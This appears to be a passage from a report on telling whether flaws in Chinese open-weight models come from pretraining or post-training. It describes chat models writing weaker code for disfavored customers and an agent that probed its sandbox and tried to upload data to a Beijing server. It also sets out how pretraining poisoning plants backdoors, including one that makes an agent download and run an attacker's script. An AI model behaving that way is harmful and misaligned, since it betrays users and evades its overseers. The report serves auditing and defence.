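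Subtracting only the two triggered rates, 40 and 22, would also have given 18, but only because the two models have the same rate without the phrase. If the control wrote worse code in general, with rates of 32 percent with the phrase and 30 percent without it, that shortcut would give 8 points, while the full calculation would still give 18.

To see what the calculation assumes, split each gap into parts. Let $b$ be the part that comes from the base, $s$ the part from data both companies used, $p$ the part from the rest of the developer's post-training and $q$ the part from the rest of the control's. Then

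$$D = (b + s + p) - (b + s + q) = p - q$$

So $D$ measures the developer's contribution only if the control's own training had little effect on the gap and the parts simply add up. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) provides some evidence that they don't. It started from copies of a model that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1 percent of the total. Every copy then received the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but the effects of that training still depended on the last stretch of pretraining. A weakness in a base could likewise grow under one company's post-training and fade under another's, and the calculation would attribute all of the growth to the first company.

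The auditor also needs enough answers. For CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks five times each for every trigger phrase, or 250 answers per rate. With 250 answers for each of the four rates in the example, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.22 \times 0.78 + 0.20 \times 0.80}{250}} \approx 0.054$$

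or 5.4 points, if the answers are independent. The 18-point result would then have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 29 points. An effect of 8 points would often go undetected, and the auditor would need roughly 860 answers per rate to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

Testing many phrases can also produce false positives by chance. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of customer and place. If none of them had any effect, about six would still pass the usual 5 percent significance test. Lawfare suspected that CrowdStrike had highlighted its most egregious results. An auditor can guard against this by picking out the worst phrases in one round of testing and measuring them again on new tasks.

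### Which controls exist for Chinese base models

Many companies have built models on Chinese ones, but few of these models can serve as controls. A control has to start from the published base, because a model that starts from the developer's chat model inherits the post-training that the auditor wants to study.

| Model | Made by | Starting point | Control for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogito v2.1 671B | Deep Cogito | DeepSeek V3-Base | V3, R1 and their updates |
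| INTELLECT-3 | Prime Intellect | GLM-4.5-Air-Base | GLM-4.5-Air |
| Mathematics models | Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B, within limits |
| R1 1776 | Perplexity | DeepSeek-R1, a chat model | None |
| Westernized Qwen3-Coder | Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder, a chat model | None |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | Kimi K2.5, which has no published base | None |
| Tenet | Harvey | Kimi K3, probably the chat model | None |

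Cogito v2.1 is the only control in the table at the scale of DeepSeek's flagships. *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) explains that Deep Cogito, an American company, took DeepSeek's open base model and did the post-training itself.

Cogito is a worse match for V3.1 than for V3 or R1 because DeepSeek extended the pretraining of V3.1's base by nearly 6 percent, which could account for a difference between Cogito and V3.1. Neither V4 base seems to have a large independent fine-tune, so an auditor of V4-Pro would have to train a control or pay someone to do it.

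INTELLECT-3 is a 106-billion-parameter model from the American company Prime Intellect. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe its supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in detail and name the datasets. Z.ai published its GLM-4.5 bases from before mid-training, so a difference-in-differences result using INTELLECT-3 would cover Z.ai's mid-training as well as its post-training. An auditor may welcome the wider coverage, but shouldn't attribute the result to post-training alone.

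Perplexity, an AI search company, made R1 1776 to remove political censorship from DeepSeek-R1. According to eWeek, experts identified about 300 topics that R1 might censor, and the company put together a set of prompts likely to draw censored answers and trained the model to respond openly. R1 1776 is easy to mistake for a control, because it comes from an outside company and behaves very differently from R1 on sensitive subjects. But if $\delta_{\text{R1}}$ is DeepSeek's post-training and $\epsilon$ is Perplexity's, then

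$$\theta_{\text{R1 1776}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \delta_{\text{R1}} + \epsilon$$

and subtracting R1 leaves only $\epsilon$. A backdoor from DeepSeek's post-training would be in both models unless Perplexity happened to remove it. If R1 1776 produced the rates of 39 and 20 percent from the example, an auditor who took it for a control would wrongly blame the base.

The tests in Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card wouldn't settle the matter either. They show that the model improved on sensitive topics and matched R1 on reasoning benchmarks, but a flaw that appears only in one customer's code wouldn't affect either result.

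Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, compared Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder with a copy from which the security company Hirundo had removed political alignment. Gaps in code security between customers disappeared in the copy, which suggests that they depended on that alignment. Hirundo sells this kind of editing, so it has an interest in the result. Luria also presents the experiment as proof that the vulnerability is in the weights, but nearly everything a model does on someone's own machines comes from its weights. The experiment can't show whether Alibaba's pretraining or post-training created the gaps.

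The starting checkpoint of a commercial product is often unclear. Xinhua's *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026) reports that Harvey, a legal software company, built Tenet on Kimi K3, but doesn't name the checkpoint. Moonshot published only K3's chat model, so Harvey probably started there. A broader survey, *Guided Intelligence* by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested models from ten companies, including some that had built on Chinese models, and found official Chinese framing in models from all ten. Inheritance would explain this, but without a list of starting checkpoints, we can't tell whether the framing came from the base models or the chat models.

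Another chat model from the same developer is also a poor control. *R1dacted* (2025) found that V3 censored in similar ways to R1 but significantly less often. V3 also contributed to R1's training. Using V3 as the control would subtract whatever DeepSeek had put into both models.

### What can spoil a control

Models that two companies fine-tune from the same base share an architecture but still differ in data, training objective, size of update and history. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) makes this point about released models in general, so the researchers trained their own pairs of models with the same prompts, answers and number of updates. An outside auditor can't match DeepSeek's data because DeepSeek hasn't released it.

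Some mismatches are easy to spot. Prime Intellect kept only English text in the second stage of INTELLECT-3's fine-tuning, so a gap that appears only with Chinese prompts could come from the difference in language training. Huan and colleagues trained their models on mathematics, so they might do badly on web security for reasons unrelated to any trigger.

The way a model is run can also affect the results. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with a set of mostly Western models on subjects sensitive in China. R1 stood out, but the version hosted by Amazon did not. An auditor should therefore run both sets of weights on the same machines, with the same system prompt and sampling settings. According to the study, a different set of comparison models, such as Asian ones, could also have changed its results.

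Shared distillation sources are harder to deal with. INTELLECT-3's first round of fine-tuning used about 217 billion tokens from datasets that contain reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1. Prime Intellect also took several thousand research questions from a dataset that Z.ai had released. If Z.ai trained GLM-4.5-Air on R1's answers too, a pattern from those answers could appear in both models, and the auditor might attribute it to GLM's base.

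A CrowdStrike test suggests that the behavior auditors worry about can spread this way. CrowdStrike tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The same political phrases that made R1's code worse also made this model's code worse, often by more. The model doesn't contain DeepSeek's base, so training on R1's answers was enough to pass on the pattern. The European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* page reports no published post-training data, so nobody outside Deep Cogito can check for this in Cogito. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* says, though, that the recipe for the previous 671-billion-parameter version included distillation.

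A weakly trained control causes a different error. Suppose a phrase multiplies the odds of flawed code by 2.67 in any model with a certain base. In the developer's model, the rate rises from 20 to 40 percent. In a control that starts at 5 percent, perhaps because it writes only short and simple programs, the same multiplication gives 12.3 percent. The calculation in points then gives

$$D = (40 - 20) - (12.3 - 5) = 12.7$$

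and blames the developer for something that came entirely from the base. An auditor can avoid this particular mistake by comparing odds instead of points, but it is safer to choose a control of similar ability.

Both large controls perform well. INTELLECT-3 beat GLM-4.5-Air on all six benchmarks that Senghaas and colleagues report, including a coding benchmark where it scored 69.3 percent against 61.5. Deep Cogito described the earlier version of its model as level with DeepSeek's latest models. A control could still do well on benchmarks but poorly on the long agent tasks for which a company plans to use the model.

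Good controls are expensive. Prime Intellect used 512 H200 GPUs over two months, including trial runs. That is up to 750,000 GPU-hours, or $1.5 million at an assumed $2 per hour. V4-Pro uses about four times as many weights per token as INTELLECT-3, so similar training might cost $6 million. Deep Cogito's spending suggests that a careful team could do it for less. The company said its first eight models cost under $3.5 million, including data and more than 1,000 experiments, according to VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*.

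Few companies would pay this much to vet a free model, but a government or an industry group could, and every auditor could then use the same control. A much cheaper control is enough for some purposes. An auditor could try to turn V4-Pro-Base into a passable assistant by fine-tuning it on a few thousand ordinary conversations. If that assistant writes insecure code only for the water company, the auditor has strong evidence that the behavior comes from the base. If it doesn't, the auditor has learned less, because light training may not bring the behavior out.

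### Conditional misbehavior that nobody planted

Even if the control is good and the developer's post-training clearly accounts for the 18 points, a planted backdoor is only one possible explanation. Research in 2026 found that ordinary training can also unintentionally produce bad behavior that depends on a trigger.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, trace many such cases to the way developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each with its own style. A model can learn to treat the style as a cue. Their search tool builds prompts from combinations of features, keeps the features that appear in the worst failures and repeats the process. It found strange responses in every leading model they tested. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the right answer.

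Researchers traced two flaws in Tülu 3, a chat model that the research institute Ai2 trained from Llama 3.1, to its public training data. The model sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses are in a single coding collection. Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject false claims in the form "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the model learned to reject true claims in that form too. Removing those examples, or adding some with true claims, reduced the error.

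One of their tests closely resembles a difference-in-differences comparison. They rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of one of Tülu 3's training collections. Tülu 3's answers became 70 percent shorter and its performance fell by 14 percent, while Qwen2-7B hardly changed. Qwen2 has a different base, so this comparison alone couldn't rule out Tülu 3's Llama base as the cause. The evidence that post-training was responsible came from Tülu 3's public training data.

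None of these quirks is dangerous, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes some that are much closer to what an auditor fears. Earlier research had found that training a model on one kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave broadly. Two common remedies, mixing in good data and training on good data afterward, made the models look safe in standard tests, but some of the bad behavior still appeared in response to cues from the original data.

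In one experiment, a fifth of the training examples for OpenAI's GPT-4o were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes for other dishes. After this training, 8.7 percent of the model's answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful, compared with none of its answers to someone bored on a road trip.

In another experiment, 20 percent of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations. Misaligned answers to ordinary questions stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and below 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1. But when the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, the rates rose to 22.3 percent for GPT-4o and 31.2 percent for GPT-4.1. Mixing the data had the same effect on DeepSeek-V3.1. Training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code worked better than mixing. The rate with the Python format was then 0.41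 percent, about ten times the rate without it.

Dubiński and colleagues write that the result "resembles a backdoor, but one that is learned incidentally". Only the triggers were accidental, because the researchers supplied the bad data on purpose. They also used small supervised fine-tuning runs without reinforcement learning. Still, a company that buys data from many suppliers could easily include some insecure code without noticing.

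Accidental triggers also vary between training runs. In a third experiment, the researchers used different random seeds to train GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers in the persona of Hitler, under a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Given the new instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90 percent of the time. A single control could differ this much from the developer's model by chance. Several controls would show the normal range, but V3-Base has only one at full scale.

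This makes false alarms more likely than in the earlier calculation. With 2 percent of clean models wrongly flagged, a flagged model had a little over a 40 percent chance of containing a planted behavior. If accidental triggers raise that rate to 10 percent, the 950 clean models produce 95 false alarms alongside the same 14 correct detections, and the chance drops to about 13 percent.

A control can't remove these alarms, because the accident happened in the developer's own post-training and is part of $p$. Testing inputs that resemble the trigger may help distinguish an accident from sabotage. The model trained on fish recipes reacted to the sea in general, so an accident is more likely if the missing input check affects every utility company, or every prompt laid out like a certain kind of configuration file. A flaw that affects one company and none of its close competitors is harder to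 explain as an accident. Neither pattern is conclusive, since a clumsy saboteur could produce a broad trigger, and a few bad training examples that contain the same name could accidentally make that name a narrow trigger.

The distinction may not matter to an organization deciding whether to deploy the model. Insecure code for the water company lets attackers in whether or not anyone intended it. Intent matters much more to a government considering a public accusation, and it would probably need the training data or a witness to settle the question.

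## What comparisons have found in Chinese models

Political censorship is the best available test of whether comparing a chat model with its base can locate behavior that a government wanted. China requires AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, and anyone can see the result by asking a Chinese chat model about Tiananmen Square. An auditor therefore knows the trigger, the behavior and who wanted it, much more than they would know about a backdoor. If the comparison can show which stage of training introduced a behavior, it should work for censorship.

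Researchers have often measured censorship in Chinese chat models but rarely in true base models such as V3-Base, and none of the studies below tests one. The evidence about training stages is therefore indirect, though some of it is fairly good.

### Where DeepSeek's censorship comes from

*R1dacted* collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o on topics that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet. It discarded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful, and kept those that DeepSeek-R1 censored, about 10,030 in all. OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83 percent of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, because many of them asked for something dangerous. An auditor who counted R1's refusals on that set without first filtering out the harmful prompts would have mistaken a lot of ordinary caution for political control.

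R1 normally reasons at length before it answers. When it censored a question, it left the reasoning section empty and gave a stock reply, which was a positive statement about China in 97.3 percent of cases and a refusal in the rest. Post-training almost certainly taught R1 to skip its reasoning on certain subjects, because a base model has had little or no training on the markers around that reasoning. The content of the replies could come from pretraining. One reply begins by calling Taiwan an inalienable part of China's territory, a standard phrase in Chinese state media that very likely appeared many times in V3's pretraining data.

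R1 censors significantly more often than V3. DeepSeek released R1 about a month after V3 and trained both from V3-Base, so the difference seems to come from post-training alone.

The way the researchers chose their prompts weakens this comparison, though. Suppose R1 and V3 would each censor a random half of 20,000 prompts. If the researchers keep only the 10,000 that R1 censors, V3 will censor about 5,000 of those and look half as censorious as R1, although the two are equal. A fair test would use prompts selected without using either model. Even a real difference would show only when the censorship increased, because both models would share any lean toward the official line that V3-Base already had, and it would cancel out.

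Some censorship happens outside the model's weights. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Chinese about 646 topics through DeepSeek's own online service. The service rejected four prompts with an error message and returned blank replies to eight more. Comparing downloaded models can't detect a filter that runs on DeepSeek's servers.

On another 72 topics (about 11 percent), R1's reasoning stayed on the subject but its answer contained none of the prompt's key words. This happened on none of 20 unrelated topics, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics. That comparison offers limited support, because even at a rate of 11 percent, a sample of 20 would contain no such answers about one time in ten.

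The term "base model" in these papers could easily mislead readers looking for a base comparison. *R1dacted* says the censorship is embedded in "the base model", but the term there refers to R1's downloadable weights, as opposed to the chatbot on DeepSeek's website. Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to a "base model", DeepSeek-V3, and compared its answers with R1's. This was probably the V3 chat model, in which case they compared two chat models.

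Censorship that is easy to remove may still have come from pretraining, since prompts and further training can change habits that a model acquired there. In *R1dacted*, a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions) worked on about 98 percent of the prompts tested. Luria reports that Hirundo's editing cut censored or party-aligned answers in another Chinese model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 89.8 to 2.8 percent on Hirundo's own benchmark. These results show that the models can produce uncensored answers, but not that post-training added the censorship.

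### The ten-model refusal study

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the request instead of the model. In September 2026, they tested ten chat models from the United States, China and the open-weight community on political requests that differed only in whether the activity took place in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China.

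The team also varied whether a request expressed an opinion or helped people organize, and whether it supported or opposed the government. Whether the request involved organizing mattered more than which side it took. Chinese models refused requests to mobilize people more often even when the event was peaceful and in favor of the government, which is hard to explain as general caution. This pattern matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism alone but removed posts that could bring people together.

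Comparing Chinese models with American ones worked less well. The overall difference in political refusals depended on which models the team included. Liu and colleagues also write that such comparisons can't isolate the effect of regulation, because Chinese and American models also differ in training data, architecture and alignment choices. Their experiments within each model avoid that problem, but the team doesn't claim to know which part of development produced the pattern.

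A base model could help here, but not by counting refusals. Base models seldom refuse anything, so the comparison would attribute nearly all refusals to post-training, whether they concern Tiananmen or bombs. It would be more informative to measure slant. An auditor could give both models the opening of a news article about a protest in China and compare the probabilities of an official description, $o$, and a critical one, $c$:

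$$\Delta = \ln\frac{P_{\text{chat}}(o)}{P_{\text{chat}}(c)} - \ln\frac{P_{\text{base}}(o)}{P_{\text{base}}(c)}$$

Suppose the base model gives the official description a probability of 30 percent and the critical one 20 percent, while the chat model gives them 60 and 2 percent. The log ratio of official to critical is 3.4 for the chat model and 0.4 for the base model, so $\Delta$ is 3.0 and most of the slant comes from post-training. The auditor would then repeat the test with the same protest moved to another country, as Liu and colleagues did, to check whether the shift is specific to China.

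The base model's 0.4 would also be interesting, because some political slant could enter in pretraining without anyone at the developer choosing it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found state-controlled media in training data and showed that exposure to such media can make a model describe more favorably the institutions those media promote. Comparing the chat model with the base would subtract any slant that came from pretraining.

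### A crosscoder between Qwen and Llama

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, by Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken, is the best-known example of a comparison that found censorship without a targeted search for it. They trained crosscoders, the shared dictionaries described earlier, on pairs of models from different developers, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

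An ordinary crosscoder tends to represent concepts as shared by both models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model in advance. A latent reserved for Qwen has no direction in Llama, so it can only help reconstruct Qwen's activations. Among Qwen's reserved latents, they found one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Weakening it made Qwen more willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and strengthening it produced more praise for the government. Llama had a reserved latent for American exceptionalism.

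The result is encouraging for auditors because nobody gave the crosscoder a list of political topics. But it can't show when Qwen acquired the behavior. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be what pretraining and post-training contributed to some political tendency in Qwen, and $l_0$ and $l_1$ the same for Llama. If the contributions simply add up, comparing the two chat models gives

$$(q_0 + q_1) - (l_0 + l_1) = (q_0 - l_0) + (q_1 - l_1)$$

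A large total difference between Qwen and Llama could mean that Alibaba trained Qwen to follow the party line in post-training. It could also mean that Qwen's pretraining data contained more Chinese state media than Llama's, or that Meta's training pushed Llama the other way. The two models have no common checkpoint that would let researchers separate these causes.

This can be fixed for Qwen3-8B because Alibaba published its base model. Subtracting the base leaves only $q_1$. An auditor could run the base on the same text, check whether the party latent is active there, and strengthen or weaken it to see whether the base's continuations change. Activity alone would prove little, since a base model needs some representation of party language to predict a newspaper editorial. Finding a latent that is active in both models but makes only the chat model avoid a question would be more informative.

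Jiralerspong and Bricken also found the party latent in a second model, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen3-8B-Base on R1's answers. Two companies post-trained the same base and both models have the latent, so it may come from the base. But R1 is itself censored, so its answers could also have taught the second model the same tendency. A Qwen3-8B-Base fine-tune from a developer that used no Chinese model's outputs would be a much better control than DeepSeek's model.

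### Weaker code for disfavored customers

Insecure code may be harder for users to notice than censorship. Two security companies report that Chinese models write worse code for customers the Chinese government dislikes, which is similar to the water company backdoor.

Luria reports that in CrowdStrike's 2025 study, whose design is described in the previous section, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2 percent of the time when the request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19 percent without such a phrase. In one case, it wrote a web app for a Uyghur community center without any logins.

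If each of these rates comes from 250 independent answers, the standard error of the 8.2-point difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.272 \times 0.728 + 0.19 \times 0.81}{250}} \approx 0.038$$

so the difference is about 2.2 standard errors. That would be fairly convincing for a phrase chosen in advance, but much less so for one picked from 121. CrowdStrike's own suggested explanation was also innocent of any plan to sabotage code. Training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it negative associations with certain names, which then affected unrelated work.

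In October 2026, Hirundo tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct with a stricter definition of a flaw, using one task from BaxBench, a benchmark that runs each app and attacks it with ready-made exploits. The model had to build a service where users sign up, log in and store a secret, and only the customer's name changed between prompts. Hirundo generated 190 apps for each named customer and 380 for neutral ones. Apps for a US defense contractor were 19 percent more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets.

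These are relative increases, and their statistical strength depends heavily on the starting rate:

| Rate for the Chinese contractor | Rate for the US contractor, 19% higher | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35.7% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 59.5% | 1.9 |
| 70% | 83.3% | 3.1 |

Pairing the neutral, American, Chinese and Hong Kong customers for each of two kinds of flaw gives twelve possible comparisons, and a few could look striking by chance. When the prompt included a security instruction, the US contractor's apps were 27 percent more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, but that test had only 70 apps for each prompt.

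The gaps disappeared in the copy of the model edited by Hirundo, which sells this service. As explained in the previous section, that result doesn't show which stage of training created the gaps.

Luria also summarizes a separate study by the consulting firm Booz Allen, which tested four coding models from China. Three of them produced less secure code if the prompt named the US government as the customer, and the increase in vulnerabilities was largest for Qwen3-Coder, at 130 percent. Hirundo's and Booz Allen's results for Qwen3-Coder agree in direction but differ greatly in size, perhaps because Hirundo counted only flaws that a working attack could exploit. Booz Allen is a large US government contractor, so it isn't a neutral party either, and it didn't repeat Hirundo's experiment. Independent researchers could easily repeat Hirundo's experiment, because the model, its edited copy and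 the benchmark are all public.

Neither CrowdStrike nor Hirundo included a base model in its comparison. For R1, an auditor could add V3-Base or, more easily, Cogito v2.1, the control built on V3-Base.

The obvious base model to compare with Qwen3-Coder is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a general model of the same size from the same family. An auditor would first have to check that the coding model was trained from it. Alibaba may also have done a lot of extra pretraining on code in between, and the effects of that would show up in the comparison as if they came from post-training.

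### The Qwen3.8-Flash-Next upload attempt

In October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own AI models, reported something more dramatic than weak code in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model has 125 billion parameters and uses 6 billion of them per token. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, quotes a description of the model as an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture. Alibaba had released it in August, and by late October people had downloaded it more than three million times, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a German article on the incident.

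Cohere was testing a Qwen3.8 model on a Microsoft benchmark for security analysts. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, explains that the task was to write a rule that detects when a malicious script is downloaded with curl, a common transfer tool, and then run. Instead, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools were installed and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* stresses that the model had just stated in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

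Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection. Even a successful upload would not have leaked the information the model had just looked up, because the string contained none of it. Cohere saw the behavior in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports Cohere's estimate that a service with 10 million agent turns a week could still see up to 100 such calls. Alibaba had not commented when the early reports appeared, including AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026).

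Cohere then fed the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of continuations. Between 23 and 36 percent of them targeted the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent. This large shift shows how strongly the preceding text affects what the model writes next, so these percentages don't indicate how often it would start a transfer unprompted.

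Three days later, the security company Check Point published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), for which it had replayed the moment 64 times. According to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026), Check Point gave the model the recorded command up to the destination and let it fill in the rest. The replays produced 52 different hosts, some of them local-looking or invalid, so no single host can have appeared more than 13 times, or in about a fifth of the replays. This counts heavily against the idea that someone had trained the model to send data to one address whenever it reached this point.

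In a second experiment, Check Point started earlier in the recording and swapped the order in which the text mentioned curl and another tool, wget. This change alone affected how often the model wrote a network command with curl. But Wes points out, and Check Point acknowledges, that both experiments begin after the model has started to use a tool, so they can't measure how often it would choose to do so when given a fresh task.

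Several explanations for the upload remain. The model may have been testing its detection rule, as some security engineers argued, although the task concerned downloads, not uploads. It may have been repeating a habit from training environments that ran on Alibaba's own cloud, which Cohere accepts as possible and many outsiders consider likely. Somebody may also have planted the behavior, but there is no direct evidence of this. Franzen asked the storage service about the Beijing address and learned that it did not exist, though the address might have existed during Cohere's test.

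Cohere had a commercial reason to publicize the incident, and it did not publish results for other models under the same conditions. A fair comparison would be expensive because, at a rate of one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 calls per model for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

A base model would allow a test that takes less compute. Cohere published the recording, including the exact tokens, so an auditor could run it once through the chat model and once through the base, then compare the probabilities at every step. Suppose the chat model gave starting the upload a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the base gave it about the same probability, the behavior probably predates post-training. If the base gave it 1 in 10 million, post-training made it a hundred times more likely. Before running the test, the auditor would have to rewrite the recording as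 a plain command-line session, because the base may not have been trained on the tool-use markers.

The rival explanations predict different results in some of these tests, but not in all of them:

| Explanation | Base model, same recording | Other developers' chat models, same task |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the detection rule | Could be likely or unlikely | Occasional uploads to various hosts |
| Habit from Alibaba's training environments | Unlikely, unless pretraining included them | Few uploads to Alibaba |
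| Behavior planted in post-training | Unlikely | Few uploads to Alibaba |

The last two rows are nearly identical. A comparison with the base model could show that post-training taught the model to upload files to Alibaba's cloud, but not whether anyone intended it to. The scattered hosts that Check Point found are more useful for answering that question, and Check Point didn't need a base model to find them.

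It is unclear whether anyone outside Alibaba could run the base test. KIberblick mentions compressed versions of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and offshoots for coding, but no base model. The tests that Cohere and Check Point described used only the released chat model. Older Qwen bases are a poor substitute because Qwen3.8-Flash-Next previews a new architecture, so any difference in outputs would reflect both Alibaba's new pretraining and its post-training.

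## Behavior planted during pretraining

Experiments with planted backdoors show that a behavior can enter a model during pretraining, barely appear in the base model, and become common only after someone trains the model on entirely clean data. The base-model test suggested for Alibaba's upload attempt can therefore give the wrong answer, because it assumes that if a chat model is much more likely than its base to do something, post-training taught it to.

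### Backdoors that survive post-training

Researchers long planted backdoors by fine-tuning finished models because pretraining is expensive. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch. Poisoned text made up 0.1 percent of each model's 100 billion training tokens. Triggers made the models write gibberish, repeat their prompts or comply with harmful requests. An attack with no trigger made them favor one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson's, or favor a false claim.

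After clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training, every behavior persisted except compliance with harmful requests. The gibberish trigger worked on up to 100 percent of prompts and still had a clear effect when only 0.001 percent of the training data was poisoned. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote no more gibberish than clean ones.

Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models are not harder to poison, although the result above had implied they would be, since a fixed percentage of a larger corpus is more text. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to plant a trigger that made the model output gibberish, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.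 If 250 documents were also enough for V4.1-Flash, they would make up about one token in 100 million of its pretraining data.

Gibberish is an easy behavior to learn, though, and the team did not test whether it survives realistic post-training. They did run a smaller test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, using a trigger that switched its output from English to German. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples chosen to counteract the switch cut the trigger's success rate almost to zero.

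*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes the pretraining runs closest to a modern developer's. The team trained models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and planted two harmless triggers, which switch the output from English to French or German. The triggers worked about 90 percent of the time in the smallest model and 98 to 99 percent in the other two. A backdoor can therefore survive in a base model trained on trillions of clean tokens.

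### A backdoor that appears after clean fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behavior, a backdoor meant to make an agent write a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. They trained models with Qwen3's architecture from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. They then used clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that writes commands for a computer's command line.

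One trigger was a rare string of characters in material the agent reads, such as a chat message pasted into the request. The other was any file path containing the company name "anthropic". This second trigger works much like the water company's name, because users would supply it themselves in ordinary work.

The researchers sampled 32 answers to each of about 1,000 requests and counted a request as a success if at least one of its answers contained the command. The table gives the average of three training runs with the more effective of two kinds of poisoned text.

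| Trigger | Model size | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Company name | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Company name | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
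| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

According to Hu and colleagues, the rates are low in the base models because those models have not yet learned the chat template. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the template, and the backdoor appears even though the fine-tuning data contains no mention of the backdoor. Later training stages change little.

The three runs of the largest base model averaged 30.2 percent but varied widely. The lowest scored 1.3 percent and the highest 85.0, so the remaining one must have scored about 4.3. The backdoor was nearly invisible in the two lower-scoring runs. In the highest-scoring run, the command appeared in about 11 percent of individual answers, often enough for 32 attempts to produce it on most requests. After full post-training, the average rate for individual answers at this size was 50.9 percent.

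The poison almost certainly caused the behavior, because models that went through the same training without it never wrote the command, even when the request contained a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models never wrote the command in a standard test of command-line requests. When the researchers removed the rare string from their own test requests, the command appeared in at most 0.06 percent of answers. The company-name trigger worked equally well on file paths absent from the training data. The poisoned 4B bases averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3, so a capability test would not have revealed the problem.

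This backdoor needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish trigger. With 250, the attack failed in every model tested. With 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4 percent of requests in a single run of the 4B model. With 50,000, the three model sizes, each trained once, reached 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 percent, from smallest to largest. These results are too erratic to show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters more. The near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found may therefore not hold for more complex behavior.

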